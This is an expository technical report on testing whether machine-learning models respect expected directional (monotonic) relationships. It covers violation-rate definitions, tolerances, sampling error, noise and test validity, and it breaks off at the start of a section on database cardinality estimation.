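# Testing whether learned predictors respect known directional relationships

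## What a directional check is, and the two ways a model can fail it

A directional check, or sign check, tests whether a trained model's prediction moves in the expected direction when an analyst changes one of its inputs. People often know the direction of an effect without knowing its size. Raising the price of a train ticket should not attract more passengers, and narrowing a database query should not return more rows. If the predictions move the other way, the model, its training data or the expectation itself may be wrong, and much of the work is finding out which. Economists and software engineers came to these checks separately, for different reasons, and the terminology is still unsettled.

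### Why held-out accuracy leaves the question open

A predictor is a function *f* that takes a description of a case and returns an output, such as the probability that a traveller buys a ticket or tomorrow's flow in a river. The description consists of inputs, which in the ticket example might include the price, the length of the journey and the traveller's income. A predictor is *learned* when a training procedure selects it from a large family of candidate functions, by adjusting their internal numbers until the outputs fit a collection of past cases with recorded outcomes. Zhang, Harman and colleagues (2019) point out in *Machine Learning Testing* that a fault in a learned predictor may therefore lie in the data as well as in the code.

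Developers usually judge a predictor by its held-out accuracy. They keep some recorded cases out of training, run the predictor on them and compare its outputs with what happened. The score is a fair guide to average performance on new cases of the same kind. It provides little information about how the output responds when one input changes, because each held-out case appears with only one set of inputs. For example, the data may record what a traveller did at a price of 3, but not what the same traveller would have done at a price of 4 with everything else unchanged.

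Suppose that in a railway's past sales, expensive trains were always fast, cheap trains were always slow, and both sold equally well. A predictor that lowers its sales estimate as price rises and raises it as speed rises would fit these sales. So would one with both effects reversed, or one that ignores price and speed. The held-out cases come from the same sales, so all three predictors score alike. Their predictions differ only when somebody raises the price of a slow train.

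D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training set-up underspecified when it can return many predictors that do about equally well on held-out cases but behave differently elsewhere. They trained batches of models that differed only in arbitrary choices such as the random seed, which sets the random starting point of training, and then stress-tested them on specially designed inputs. In every application they tried, including medical imaging and prediction from health records, models with equivalent held-out scores diverged on the stress tests. A developer who looks only at held-out accuracy therefore gets an arbitrary one of these predictors. One of them may well respond correctly to price, and the paper's results suggest that requiring the right behaviour need not reduce accuracy, but the developer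 has to test for it.

### How a check runs

Before seeing what the model does, the analyst states the expectation that the probability of a purchase should not rise with the price. The analyst then chooses a case, such as a particular traveller at a price of 2, and records the model's output. Next, the analyst changes the price to 3, keeps every other input the same, and queries the model again. The comparison is a violation if the probability has risen by more than a stated tolerance, the smallest change that counts as real movement. The check does not require knowing whether the traveller bought a ticket.

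*Specifying and Testing k-Safety Properties for Machine-Learning Models* (Christakis, Eniser and colleagues, 2023) presents one such check as a short program for models trained on COMPAS, a dataset of criminal records used to predict who will reoffend. The program picks a person, adds between 1 and 10 felonies to the record, and discards the case if the new total exceeds 20. Otherwise, it runs the model on both versions of the record and reports a bug if the predicted risk is lower for the longer one. Testing this kind of expectation takes two runs of the model, whereas a rule that applicants with no income should get no loan takes only one, because a single output can violate it.

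The property at stake is monotonicity. Write $x_j$ for the input under test and $x_{-j}$ for all the others. A model is monotone increasing in $x_j$ if

$$f(a, x_{-j}) \le f(b, x_{-j}) \quad \text{whenever } a < b,$$

for every setting of the other inputs. It is monotone decreasing if the inequality runs the other way. Put < in place of ≤ and the model is *strictly* monotone, which rules out flat stretches as well as reversals. The price expectation asks for a model that is monotone decreasing in price.

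The definition covers every pair of values and every possible traveller, whereas an analyst tests only a finite number of pairs. One violation beyond the tolerance therefore refutes monotonicity, but passing every test does not prove it, as Chen, Kuo and colleagues (2018) point out in *Metamorphic Testing*, a review of a software-testing method that strongly influenced these checks.

Holding every other input fixed can also be unrealistic. When a patient's cancer status changes, other entries in the medical record would ordinarily change with it. *Responsiveness Verification* (2025) tested whether an organ-transplant model's predicted survival moved in the right direction when cancer status changed, under three different assumptions about what else changed. For simulated patients aged 40 to 59, the violation rate was around 10% under one assumption and over 50% under the other two. Most of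 the violations behind the higher rates were no longer statistically significant after correcting for the number of tests, so the difference is less certain than these rates suggest. Still, the model and the expected direction were the same throughout, and only the assumption about the other inputs varied. The simplest convention, and the one usually used below, is to hold the other inputs fixed. This shows how the model responds to a change in one input, which may not be what a doctor wants to know about a patient.

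### Grounds for expecting a direction

How much a violation proves depends on why anyone expected the direction in the first place.

The most certain directional relationships are those that follow from logic. For example, a database query might return every row that satisfies at least one of several conditions. If one condition is removed, the new result must be a subset of the old one, as Chen and colleagues observe. This is true whatever the database contains, so if a model estimates more rows for the narrower query than for the broader one, at least one of its estimates is wrong.

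Physical laws are nearly as firm, provided their conditions hold. Heating gas in a sealed, rigid vessel raises the pressure, but if the vessel leaks, the pressure may not rise. Measurement error can also obscure a known relationship. In *Imposing and Testing for Shape Restrictions in Flexible Parametric Models*, Wolff (2016) gives the example of a rocket's acceleration, whose shape scientists know in advance even though error makes the recorded values oscillate. A predictor that fits those values closely may reproduce the oscillation.

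In economics, the direction usually follows from an assumption about behaviour. If a firm produces its output at the lowest possible cost, that cost cannot fall when the price of one of its materials rises. This conclusion does not follow if the firm fails to minimise its costs, so Wolff treats a statistical rejection of the direction as a rejection of the behavioural assumption. The expected direction in the train ticket example likewise assumes that travellers see the price only as a cost. A traveller who takes a high fare as a sign of comfort may respond differently.

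Expert judgement covers the rest, and much of practice relies on it. *DIM* (2025), which presents a training method for keeping neural networks monotone, lists healthcare, finance, energy and transport as fields where specialists use such relationships to decide whether to trust a model. Their judgement also needs checking. Wu, E and Chen (2026), in *Metamorphic Testing for Clinical ML Models*, propose that analysts cite a clinical guideline for each expectation about intensive-care patients, ask two or three physicians to review the expectation, and revise or drop it if fewer than 80% agree. Analysts would also check whether the claimed direction holds in real patient records. Wu and colleagues had completed only the first of these steps for their own list. Physicians can disagree and records can contradict them, so until the other two steps are done, a violation shows only that a model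 conflicts with an opinion.

### Sign errors, regularity failures and flat responses

An analyst who queries a model at a series of prices gets a response curve. If the curve's overall direction across the tested range is the opposite of what is expected, the model has a *sign error*. If the overall direction is right but the curve reverses somewhere in that range, the model has a *regularity failure*. A *flat response*, which shows no change beyond the tolerance, fails a strict test but passes a weak one.

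The two failures have different practical consequences. A model with a sign error would lead a railway that wanted more passengers to raise its fares. A regularity failure misleads only people comparing prices near the reversal, and a small one may not matter.

The two failures also tend to have different causes. An estimated curve can wobble even when the true relationship never reverses. Wolff explains that an estimated function of limited flexibility is an approximation, and in fitting the data as a whole it oscillates slightly above and below the true curve. An economist who took every wobble as real would reject sound theory. A sign error is harder to attribute to approximation. It suggests that the model's estimate mixes the effect of the input with the effect of something that accompanies it, as in the railway example, where the expensive trains were also fast, or that something is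 wrong with the data.

Bad data may explain a failed directional check in a small trial by Wu and colleagues. They trained three models to detect heart disease from the records of 303 patients. One model ranked patients well but predicted lower risk for those with higher cholesterol and for those with a larger ST depression, a change in the heart's electrical trace that doctors regard as a warning. They took this as a conflict between the model and clinical knowledge. But 54.5% of their patients were labeled as having the disease, exactly the share in a circulating copy of the dataset that has the "disease" and "no disease" labels swapped. If they used that copy, the model correctly learned a reversed outcome. Held-out accuracy could not have exposed the swap, because the held-out patients' labels would be swapped too.

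The meanings of these terms vary between fields. For Wolff, a cost function is "regular" only if it meets five conditions. It must rise with input prices and with the quantity produced, curve in a particular way with respect to each of these, and double when all input prices double. An economist may therefore use "failure of regularity" for any wrong slope, including what this report calls a sign error, and also for a curve that rises everywhere but bends the wrong way.

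Researchers in cell biology predict how the activity of thousands of genes changes after a drug or a genetic alteration, then compare the predictions with measurements. *LLM-Guided Retrieval for Prediction of Molecular Perturbation Responses* (2026) defines "sign accuracy" as the fraction of genes for which the predicted and measured changes have the same sign. This is an ordinary accuracy score that ignores size and uses no theory. A directional check, in the sense used here, instead compares the model with an expectation and needs no measured response. *The Delta Gap* (2026) found that two prediction methods got the direction right about half the time when the cell's real response was weak, and only modestly more often when it was strong. *VCBench* (2026) found in tests with chemical compounds that a correct direction does not guarantee a correct size.

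### Three travellers and five prices

Suppose that a model gives the following purchase probabilities for three travellers as the price of a ticket rises from 1 to 5.

| Price | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traveller A | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| Traveller B | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.52 | 0.40 | 0.30 |
| Traveller C | 0.30 | 0.35 | 0.40 | 0.45 | 0.50 |
| Average | 0.57 | 0.52 | 0.51 | 0.45 | 0.40 |

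A's curve matches the expectation. B's falls from 0.60 to 0.30 overall but rises by 0.02 between prices 2 and 3, which is a regularity failure. C's rises at every step, which is a sign error.

The model's failure rate depends on what is counted. Each traveller has four steps, making twelve in all. With the tolerance at zero, one of B's steps and all four of C's go the wrong way, so the violation rate is 5 out of 12 steps, or 42%. Counted by person, two of the three travellers, or 67%, have at least one violation. *Talking Trees* (2025), a study of decision trees built with a language model, counts in this second way. A case passes only if its curve moves correctly or stays flat throughout, so a single local reversal fails it. One of the three travellers, or 33%, has the wrong overall direction.

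The last row of the table gives yet another answer. It averages the three probabilities at each price, and the resulting curve falls at every step, so its violation rate is 0%. Analysts call such a curve a partial dependence profile. To compute one, as *Analyzing the Temporal Factors for Anxiety and Depression Symptoms* (2026) sets out, the analyst gives the input under test the same value *a* for everybody, leaves each person's other inputs as recorded and averages the model's outputs:

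$$\bar{f}(a) = \frac{f(a, z_1) + f(a, z_2) + \dots + f(a, z_n)}{n},$$

where *n* is the number of people and $z_i$ stands for the other inputs of person *i*. Here the falls in A's and B's curves outweigh the rise in C's, and C disappears. The average is a correct answer to a question about the three travellers' combined demand. It is no evidence that the model treats each of them sensibly. A better use for it, which the same study describes, is to draw the profile for many models that predict equally well. Where the profiles agree, the effect is probably a stable one. Where they diverge, the data do not determine it, which is the underspecified railway again.

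Suppose we add a traveller D, whose probability is 0.45 at every price. D has no violations on a weak test, so the rate per step drops from 42% to 31% (5 out of 16), even though the model has not improved. A model that ignored price completely would have no violations on a weak test, so a low violation rate means little unless we also know how much of the response is flat.

The rate also doesn't reflect how large the violations are. If a curve is expected to fall but rises by 0.0001 at each step, its violation rate is 100%, even though it is practically flat. A curve that falls at three steps and rises by 0.5 at the fourth has a rate of only 25%.

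### Where the checks come from

The oldest form of the check requires no second query. A linear model multiplies each input by a fixed coefficient and adds the results. If the coefficient on price is negative, the output falls as price rises, at every price and for every person, so an analyst can check the entire model by reading one sign. The same holds for logistic regression and for the simpler logit models of travel choice, where the sign of the price coefficient has long been among the first things analysts look at. Such a model can have a sign error but not a regularity failure, because its output can't switch between rising and falling as price increases.

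Economists lost this convenience when they adopted more flexible functions. For many years, Wolff recounts, they estimated production and cost with forms such as the Cobb–Douglas function, in which simple restrictions on the coefficients secure the right shape everywhere. The price of that guarantee was rigidity. The Cobb–Douglas form fixes in advance how easily a firm can substitute one input for another, and this is often the very quantity that a policy analyst wants to estimate. Economists therefore turned to forms such as the translog, which for an output *y* and inputs $x_1, \dots, x_n$ is

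$$\ln y = \beta_0 + \sum_i \beta_i \ln x_i + \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_i \sum_k \beta_{ik} \ln x_i \ln x_k .$$

When all the $\beta_{ik}$ are zero, this is the Cobb–Douglas function. Otherwise, with the usual assumption that $\beta_{ik} = \beta_{ki}$, the percentage response of output to a one per cent increase in input *i* is $\beta_i + \sum_k \beta_{ik}\ln x_k$. This response depends on the quantities of all the inputs, so it may be positive for one firm and negative for another. Because no single coefficient determines its sign, economists began computing the slope at each observation and reporting the share of observations where it had the right sign. The violation rate derives directly from that measure.

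Wolff regards the number of data points that violate the required conditions as an informal and poor statistic. A function can violate the conditions at every data point and still lie very close to one that satisfies them all, and a function with a single violation can be badly at odds with theory. The alternative is to estimate the function twice, once freely and once with the conditions imposed throughout the region of interest, and test whether the restricted version fits significantly worse. Wolff did this with a much-studied set of American production data in which earlier studies had found violations of economic theory. Under this test, the data were consistent with the theory, so the violations came from how those studies estimated and tested the function.

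Software engineers started from a different problem. Testing a program requires what they call an oracle, a way to tell whether an output is correct, and often none exists. *Metamorphic Testing* (Chen, Cheung and Yiu, 1998) gives the example of a program that finds the shortest path between two points in a large network. There are too many possible paths to check the answer against all of them. But if every link runs in both directions, the shortest distance from *a* to *b* must equal the shortest distance from *b* to *a*. If the program returns different lengths for the two directions, it has a fault, even though nobody knows the right length. The paper calls the method metamorphic because new test cases evolve out of old ones.

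The method has a good record on conventional software. Chen and colleagues report that testers using one very simple relation found over 100 faults in two popular compilers. They formally define a metamorphic relation as any necessary property that links several inputs to their outputs. The property may be an equality, as with the shortest path, or an inequality. A sign check examines an inequality between two outputs.

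Learned predictors suit the method because they usually have no oracle. As Zhang and colleagues remark, people build them to answer questions that nobody has answered yet. But the method does not transfer perfectly from ordinary software. Chen and colleagues require a relation to follow logically from the algorithm the program is supposed to carry out, and no such algorithm exists for a model that predicts ticket sales. Testers rely on a theory or a professional judgement instead, so a violation alone no longer proves that the model is wrong.

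*From Untestable to Testable*, a 2026 column by Terragni, describes about 560,000 metamorphic tests of three language models, using 36 relations. One kind of relation requires that paraphrasing the input leave the output unchanged. The models failed 18% of the tests on average. When the researchers examined 937 of the violations by hand, only about 62% were real faults. In the others, Terragni explains, a paraphrase might have changed the meaning, or two different answers might both have been acceptable.

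## How a violation rate is computed and what it measures

The violation rate for the three travellers above was 42% or 67%, depending on whether the analyst counted steps or people. The rate also depends on how far the analyst moves the input, the tolerance for small changes in the prediction in the wrong direction, and which cases are tested. Two published rates are comparable only if these choices match.

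### Slopes, steps, pairs and curves

The smallest possible comparison is a slope. The derivative $\partial f/\partial x_j$ gives the output's rate of change as $x_j$ moves by an ever smaller amount, and the software that trains neural networks can compute it exactly at almost any point. Alif and Afrin (2026), in *Monotonicity Under Federated Aggregation*, define violations this way. Let $s = +1$ if the output should rise with $x_j$ and $s = -1$ if it should fall, and let $\tau$ be the tolerance. The point *x* is a violation if

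$$s\,\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_j}(x) < -\tau ,$$

and the rate is the share of tested points where this happens. When several inputs have an expected direction, they count a point as soon as one slope is wrong. Under this convention the rate grows with the number of expectations. If a model breaks each of five expectations at a different 4% of points, the rate is 20%, although only 4% of the individual slopes are wrong.

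A decision tree's output changes in jumps and is flat between them, so its slope is zero almost everywhere. A tree whose predicted purchase probability rose at every jump as the price increased would still pass a slope test that allows flat stretches. Slopes also make little sense for inputs that only take whole-number values, such as the number of previous convictions. In both cases the analyst needs to compare the output at $x_j$ with the output at $x_j + h$, where $h$ is a finite step.

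The step size *h* determines which reversals the analyst can find. With a step of 1, Traveller B's purchase probability rose from 0.50 to 0.52 between prices 2 and 3, which made one violation in four steps. With a step of 2, the probability falls in all three comparisons (0.60 to 0.52, 0.50 to 0.40 and 0.52 to 0.30), so the violation rate is zero. A sensible step is the smallest change that somebody would act on, such as the smallest fare increase the railway would consider. In all of Alif and Afrin's experiments, though, a step of 5% of the input's range gave nearly the same violation rates as the slope.

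An analyst who has outputs at many values of an input can compare only neighbouring values, or every value with every other. *R&F-Inventory* (2026), a dataset for estimating how many people an advertising campaign will reach, uses the second method, and its violation rate covers all pairs of related test points for which the expectations fix an order. Two sequences adapted from Goldreich's *Lecture Notes on Testing Monotonicity* (2016) show that the two methods can disagree completely. In both sequences, the output should rise over 100 points.

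| Outputs at points 1 to 100 | Neighbouring steps that fall | Pairs that fall |
|---|---|---|
| 2, 1, 4, 3, and so on up to 100, 99 | 50 of 99 (51%) | 50 of 4,950 (1%) |
| 1 at the first fifty points, 0 at the last fifty | 1 of 99 (1%) | 2,500 of 4,950 (51%) |

The zigzag in the first row climbs from 2 to 99 and has a regularity failure at every other step. The sequence in the second row has a sign error, but its whole descent happens in one step. Counting neighbouring steps makes the sign error look negligible, and counting all pairs makes the zigzag's failures look negligible. *Testing Monotonicity of Real-Valued Functions on DAGs* (Yoshida, 2026) addresses the same difficulty in more complicated orderings, where very few neighbouring pairs may reverse although many distant pairs do. One of its tests samples both kinds of pair.

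A stricter test checks each person's whole prediction curve. In *How to Incorporate Monotonicity in Deep Networks While Preserving Flexibility?*, Gupta, Shukla and colleagues (2019) vary one input from its lowest to its highest value in the training data while holding the person's other inputs fixed. The curve passes only if the prediction never moves in the wrong direction. They trained neural networks with a penalty on slopes in the wrong direction. On data about airline extras, where a higher price should not make a purchase more likely, 98.5% of the curves passed. On census data, where the output was the probability of a high income, 85.6% passed.

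The share of curves with at least one violation depends on how finely the analyst divides the range, because each additional step is another chance to fail. If each step had an independent 2% chance of going in the wrong direction, about 10% of five-step curves and about 33% of twenty-step curves would fail. A per-curve rate should therefore be reported with the number of steps.

### Tolerance and flat stretches

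Alif and Afrin set their tolerance at 0.0001 on the slope of the log-odds, the quantity $\ln(p/(1-p))$ that many classifiers compute before converting it to a probability *p*. This makes their test demanding, because near *p* = 0.5 a change of 0.0001 in the log-odds moves the probability by only 0.000025, which hardly anyone would care about.

A tolerance on a slope also depends on the unit of the input. If an analyst measures price in pence instead of pounds, every slope with respect to price becomes a hundred times smaller, and a violation may fall below the tolerance even though the model's predictions are the same. The analyst can avoid this by first putting all inputs on a common scale or by setting the tolerance on the change in output over a stated step.

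Researchers who model travel choices report both strict and weak rates, under the names strong and weak regularity. The wording of the expectation should determine which applies, since "demand should not rise with price" allows a flat stretch and "demand should fall with price" does not. Tan (2026), in *Measuring Learned Monotone Temporal Aggregation at Matched Admissibility*, gives an example of what a weak test can miss. Tan compared models, all monotone by design, that score risk from a history of exposures, such as how much of a credit limit a borrower used each month. When exposures went beyond the range of the training data, the scores of some models built from decision trees went flat, while a strictly increasing model still ranked the cases. All of these models would have a weak violation rate of zero, but a lender could not use the flat scores to tell a bad exposure from a worse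 one. Reporting the shares of right, flat and wrong responses separately would show this difference.

A training penalty can be much stricter than either test. *DIM* fits a straight line to the model's predictions and penalises any rise smaller than the line's. It penalises even a curve that rises everywhere but rises more slowly towards the end, so the penalty doesn't measure how often predictions move in the wrong direction.

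### Where the test points come from

A violation rate is an average over a population of cases, and Alif and Afrin report it for three. The first is real records kept out of training. The second is random points from the input box, which contains every combination of values between each input's minimum and maximum. The third is random points from a smaller box, which limits each input to the range between its 1st and 99th percentiles. They work on federated learning, in which hospitals or other organisations train a joint model without sharing their records, so the central server has no real cases to test but can generate random ones. On six prediction tasks, ordinary models broke at least one expectation on 7% to 87% of the full box.

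Most points in a box that spans every input's range are unlike any real record. Suppose a model has 20 inputs and every real record lies in the middle half of each input's range. A random point in the box does so with probability $0.5^{20}$, or about one in a million. A violation rate computed over the box therefore mainly describes how the model extrapolates. This matters much more to a developer who expects unusual cases than to one whose future cases will look like past ones.

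A low violation rate on real records also does not guarantee a low rate elsewhere. Alif and Afrin prove that if random sampling is nowhere more than *r* times as dense as the real data, the violation rate over the box is at most *r* times the rate on the data. But if part of the box contains no data, no such limit exists, and the model can violate the expectation throughout that part without affecting the rate on real records.

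The choice of points also matters in training. Gupta and colleagues applied their penalty at the training records, while others used random points. Monteiro and colleagues (2022), in *Monotonicity Regularization*, showed that this choice determines where the trained model is monotone, and that earlier methods achieved monotonicity only in a small part of the input space. They proposed applying the penalty at a mixture of training records and random points. Alif and Afrin later compared the options across their six tasks and five penalty strengths. On real records, penalties at the training records did about as well as penalties that included random points. Over the whole box, including random points gave fewer violations in all 30 comparisons, with no loss of accuracy. Further experiments showed that the gain came from the location of the points, not their number. A developer who measures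 violations at the same kind of point used for the penalty will tend to get a misleadingly low rate.

Comparing random pairs of real records is not a sign check, because the two records differ in every input. In this comparison, an analyst counts how often the record with the higher value of the input under test has the lower output. The function $f = x_1 + b\,x_2$ is strictly increasing in $x_1$, so it has no violations. Yet if both inputs are independent and normally distributed with the same spread, the share of pairs counted as violations is $\arctan(b)/\pi$, which is 25% when $b = 1$ and 47% when $b = 10$. In Alif and Afrin's experiments, a network whose design ruled out violations scored the same on this measure as an ordinary one. They know of no published work that relies on the measure and included it because it is an easy mistake to make.

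### The size of the reversals

Since a rate counts reversals without measuring them, it needs a companion. One candidate comes from *GC-ART* (2026), which trains an image classifier to adjust the brightness of pictures by means of a curve. The curve should never fall, because a fall would make some brighter areas darker than dimmer ones. The training penalty is based on the curve's total downward movement,

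$$D = \int_0^1 \max\bigl(0, -f'(t)\bigr)\,dt .$$

In practice, an analyst adds up the falls from each grid point to the next. *GC-ART* uses 32 points, and a fall that reverses before the next point can go unnoticed.

The travellers' demand should fall as price rises, so the corresponding figure for them is the total upward movement. It is zero for A, 0.02 for B and 0.20 for C. B's rises and falls add up to 0.34, so 6% of its movement is in the wrong direction, compared with 100% for C. B's rate per step was 25%, which overstated the seriousness of a small rise.

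This total changes more predictably than a violation rate when the analyst refines the grid. Adding points can reveal wrong-way movement that had cancelled out within a longer step, but can never remove any, so the total rises towards a limit or stays the same, while the rate may go up or down. *GC-ART* divides its sum by the number of steps, so its average shrinks as the grid becomes finer. Anyone comparing grids of different sizes should multiply this average by the number of steps to recover the total.

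Twenty rises of 0.001 give the same total as a single rise of 0.02, so the largest single reversal is also worth reporting, particularly if someone will use the model to choose between two specific prices.

Mathematicians have built more formal measures of the same kind. *Measuring the lack of monotonicity in functions* (2014) proposes two indices that are zero for any function that never falls and grow as a function departs further from this. *Quantifying non-monotonicity of functions and the lack of positivity in signed measures* (2017) has separate indices for lack of increase, lack of decrease and lack of monotonicity. Separate indices are useful here because a curve that falls throughout is still monotone. If it was expected to rise, only the index for lack of increase will detect the sign error.

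### Sampling error

Suppose an analyst runs *N* independent tests and finds no violations. If the true rate is *p*, the probability of this result is $(1-p)^N$. The usual upper limit at 95% confidence is the value of *p* that makes this probability 5%:

$$p_{\max} = 1 - 0.05^{1/N} \approx \frac{3}{N}.$$

If 300 tests find no violations, the upper limit on the violation rate is 0.99%, so the true rate could still be about one violation per hundred comparisons. Alif and Afrin use the same formula for 2,000 random points, which gives a limit of 0.15%. The uncertainty is similar in size when tests find a few violations. For example, a rate of 5% in 400 independent tests has a margin of error of about two percentage points.

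The limit applies only to the population that supplied the test points, and it does not restrict how severe the remaining violations may be. It also requires that the points be chosen independently of the model, so a developer who has trained a model to respect the relationship at certain points needs new ones for the test. The limit holds for one model at a time, so someone who certifies twenty models this way should allow for one of them exceeding its limit.

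Analysts most easily overlook the need for tests to be independent. If the 300 tests are ten price steps for each of 30 travellers, and a traveller's steps tend to go wrong together, the analyst has something closer to 30 tests than 300. The upper limit on the violation rate after 30 tests with no violations is 9.5%. Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Domain-Validity-Gated Metamorphic Testing of Scientific ML Surrogates*, met this problem when a model of fluid flow failed a check on all ten frames they tested. Even if the frames had been independent, the 95% interval for the failure rate would run from 69% to 100%. Because the frames were consecutive moments of one simulation, the researchers treated the result as a description of that simulation and not as an estimate of a general failure rate. With travellers, the analyst can account for the dependence by calculating the uncertainty from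 the number of people.

More tests lower the upper limit on the violation rate but never bring it to zero. For some models, including certain loan classifiers, analysts can instead prove that no violation exists.

### When the outputs are noisy

Some models can return different outputs when given the same query twice. A language model may choose its words partly at random. Other networks use Monte Carlo dropout, which switches off a random selection of units on each query so that the spread of the outputs indicates how uncertain the model is.

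Suppose that a change in the input truly moves the output by *d* in the expected direction, and that each output carries independent, normally distributed noise with standard deviation *s*. The variances of the two outputs add up, so the difference between them has mean *d* and standard deviation $s\sqrt{2}$. The wrong sign appears with probability

$$P(\text{reversal}) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{-d}{s\sqrt{2}}\right),$$

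where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. For *d* = 0.01 and *s* = 0.02, this is Φ(−0.35), or 36%. More than a third of the comparisons look like violations, though the underlying response is monotone.

As the step shrinks toward zero, so does *d*, and the probability of an apparent reversal rises to 50%, the same rate as for a noisy model that does not respond to the input at all. With noise and no tolerance, a rate near 50% therefore suggests a flat response, and only a rate clearly above 50% suggests a sign error.

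| Test | Probability of an apparent reversal |
|---|---|
| Original test, *d* = 0.01 and *s* = 0.02 | 36% |
| Average of 16 queries at each input value | 8% |
| Step five times as long, if the response is a straight line | 4% |
| Original step with a tolerance of 0.05 | 2% |

Averaging is the safest of these, but it multiplies the number of queries by 16. A longer step can miss a real reversal, as it did with traveller B. A tolerance of 0.05 hides most real reversals smaller than that. With this much noise, a true reversal of 0.02 would exceed the tolerance in only 14% of comparisons.

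Another option is to use the same random draw for both queries. With dropout, this means switching off the same units before and after the input changes, so that no independent noise enters the comparison. Tan requires monotonicity for every randomly thinned network, which is stronger than requiring it only for their average, and presents a design that guarantees it. Networks that Tan trained with a penalty instead of this design still had violations.

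None of this applies to a model that always returns the same output for the same input. If such a model's prediction moves in the wrong direction by more than rounding error, the reversal is a real feature of the learned function, even if noise in the training data caused it.

### How far the model is from monotone

Another way to describe the damage is the smallest share of outputs that would have to change to make the model monotone. Goldreich, Goldwasser and colleagues (2000), in *Testing Monotonicity*, relate this distance to the violation rate for functions with *n* yes/no inputs and a yes/no output. Imagine a lender that approves or refuses loans on the basis of ten yes/no facts, each of which should count in the applicant's favour. Two applicants are neighbours if they differ in exactly one fact. A neighbouring pair is a violation if the lender approves the applicant without that fact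 and refuses the one with it. If *v* is the share of neighbouring pairs that are violations and ε is the distance from monotonicity, then

$$\frac{v}{2} \;\le\; \varepsilon \;\le\; n v .$$

The lower bound follows from counting. There are $2^n$ possible applicants, and each has *n* neighbours. Counting every pair once gives $n2^n/2$ pairs, of which $v\,n2^n/2$ are violations. Repairing the function requires changing at least one of the two outputs in every violation. Each output belongs to *n* pairs, so changing it can repair at most *n* violations. At least $v\,2^n/2$ outputs must therefore change, which is a fraction *v*/2 of all $2^n$ outputs.

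Goldreich and colleagues derive the upper bound by repairing the function one input at a time. For each input, they swap the two outputs in every pair that violates the expectation for that input. They prove that these swaps never increase the number of violations for any other input, so the function is monotone after *n* rounds. Each swap changes two outputs, and there are at most as many swaps as there were original violations, so the repair changes at most $n v\,2^n$ outputs, or a share of at most *nv* of all outputs.

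With *n* = 10 and *v* = 1%, there are 1,024 applicants and 5,120 neighbouring pairs, about 51 of which are violations. Between 0.5% and 10% of the outputs must change to remove the violations, so the same violation rate can mean anywhere from about five wrong decisions to about a hundred.

A better proof could not narrow the gap much, because Goldreich gives two functions that lie near its opposite ends. The first approves an applicant exactly when the first fact is absent. Half of its outputs must change to remove all violations, yet with ten inputs its violation rate is only 10%, because changing any of the other nine facts has no effect. The second approves an applicant when the number of favourable facts is odd. About half of its outputs must change too, but its violation rate is 50%. The first function always responds to the first fact in the wrong direction. Reporting a separate rate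 for each input reveals this, with 100% for the first fact and zero for the rest, which is much more informative than 10% overall.

These bounds assume that the analyst weights every possible pair equally, so the formula does not apply to a rate computed from real applicants, who cluster in a few common combinations. The counting argument for the lower bound also works for models that output probabilities, but the swapping argument does not directly apply, because a swap can create new violations when there are more than two possible outputs. The distance counts how many outputs must change, not by how much, so it does not replace a measure of size.

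### Tests that should not count

A prediction can move in the wrong direction because the test was invalid. If each input is drawn at random from its range, a test point may describe a 25-year-old with 30 years of work experience. No expectation applies to such a person, and the model has never been used to predict anything about one. Cutting off the extremes of each range does not solve this, because an age of 25 and 30 years of experience can each be ordinary on their own.

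Changing one input alone can also turn a possible case into an impossible one. If a railway's model takes the fare, the distance and the fare per kilometre as separate inputs, raising only the fare makes the three inconsistent, so the analyst has to recalculate the fare per kilometre as well. When inputs only tend to move together, as in the organ-transplant example, no formula gives the right adjustment, and the analyst has to state an assumption.

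Numerical error can also produce false violations. Many models store numbers in a 32-bit format with about seven significant digits. Near one million, neighbouring numbers in this format are 0.0625 apart, so a database model's estimate of a million rows cannot change by less than that. With a tolerance of 0.01 rows, rounding alone could create violations.

Li and colleagues turned such concerns into a checklist, or rubric, for testing scientific surrogates, which are learned models that stand in for expensive physical simulations. Their main examples predict the flow of a fluid around a cylinder. A relation between outputs qualifies as a test only if it meets four conditions:

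1. It has a basis in physics or in how the software should work.
2. The changed case satisfies the relation's preconditions.
3. The conditions at the boundaries of the simulated region, and the way of matching the two outputs, still make sense after the change.
4. The tolerance exceeds the numerical error of the measurement itself.

The rubric also separates the reasons for a bad result. Li and colleagues record a failure only when the model breaks the relation inside the domain where the relation holds. If the changed case lies outside that domain, the verdict is "out of relation domain" instead. Other verdicts cover missing preconditions, numerical problems and insufficient evidence.

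In Li and colleagues' flow experiments, mirroring the flow around a centred cylinder should mirror the model's prediction. The model failed this check badly, but the cylinder in the test data was 7.2 mm off centre, so the mirrored case was a different physical problem. They therefore ruled the exact relation out of domain for that data and built an artificial channel that was perfectly symmetrical. The model failed again, and they judged this a genuine failure. They deferred a check on the conservation of mass because it did not meet the fourth condition. Even the reference simulation appeared to break the law on the test data's coarse grid, so they could not justify any tolerance. In a study of air flowing past a wing, they rejected the same relation outright because it assumes constant density, and the air's density varied by a factor of about 2.25.

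The relations in this work are mostly symmetries and conservation laws, so it is not direct evidence that the rubric improves sign checks. However, the rubric's conditions are easy to apply to them. The analyst would need a reason for the expected direction, a changed case that could exist, an output with the same meaning before and after the change, and a tolerance above the numerical error. The main danger is that an analyst who sets the limits of the domain after seeing the results can explain away any violation, so the test plan should state those limits along with the expected direction.

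Valid relations can also miss some faults. Li and colleagues planted a fault that multiplied the flow model's output by a constant, and none of their three relations detected it at any factor between 1.1 and 4. A sign check with zero tolerance would miss it too, since doubling every output does not change whether the output rises or falls.

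## Database query estimates: when the direction follows from logic

A database query specifies which rows to return, and the system works out how to find them. If someone asks for 1960s films made by French companies, the system can find the 1960s films first and then look up their companies, or find the French companies first and then look up their films. Starting with the smaller group is usually faster, but the system has to choose before it has counted either. It therefore estimates how many rows each part of the query will return, which is called cardinality estimation. According to *How the Planner Uses Statistics*, a chapter in the manual for the widely used database PostgreSQL, these estimates provide much of the input for calculating how much work each plan would take.

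Bad estimates can make queries very slow. In *Still Asking* (2025), Leis, Gubichev and colleagues look back on an experiment in which they ran 113 queries about films on PostgreSQL. Roughly 10% of the queries did not finish in any reasonable time because of estimation errors.

### What a violation proves

Narrowing a query can only remove rows from its result, so the narrower query's true row count, $C(n)$, is never larger than the broader query's, $C(b)$. The estimates of these counts should therefore satisfy $\hat C(n) \le \hat C(b)$.

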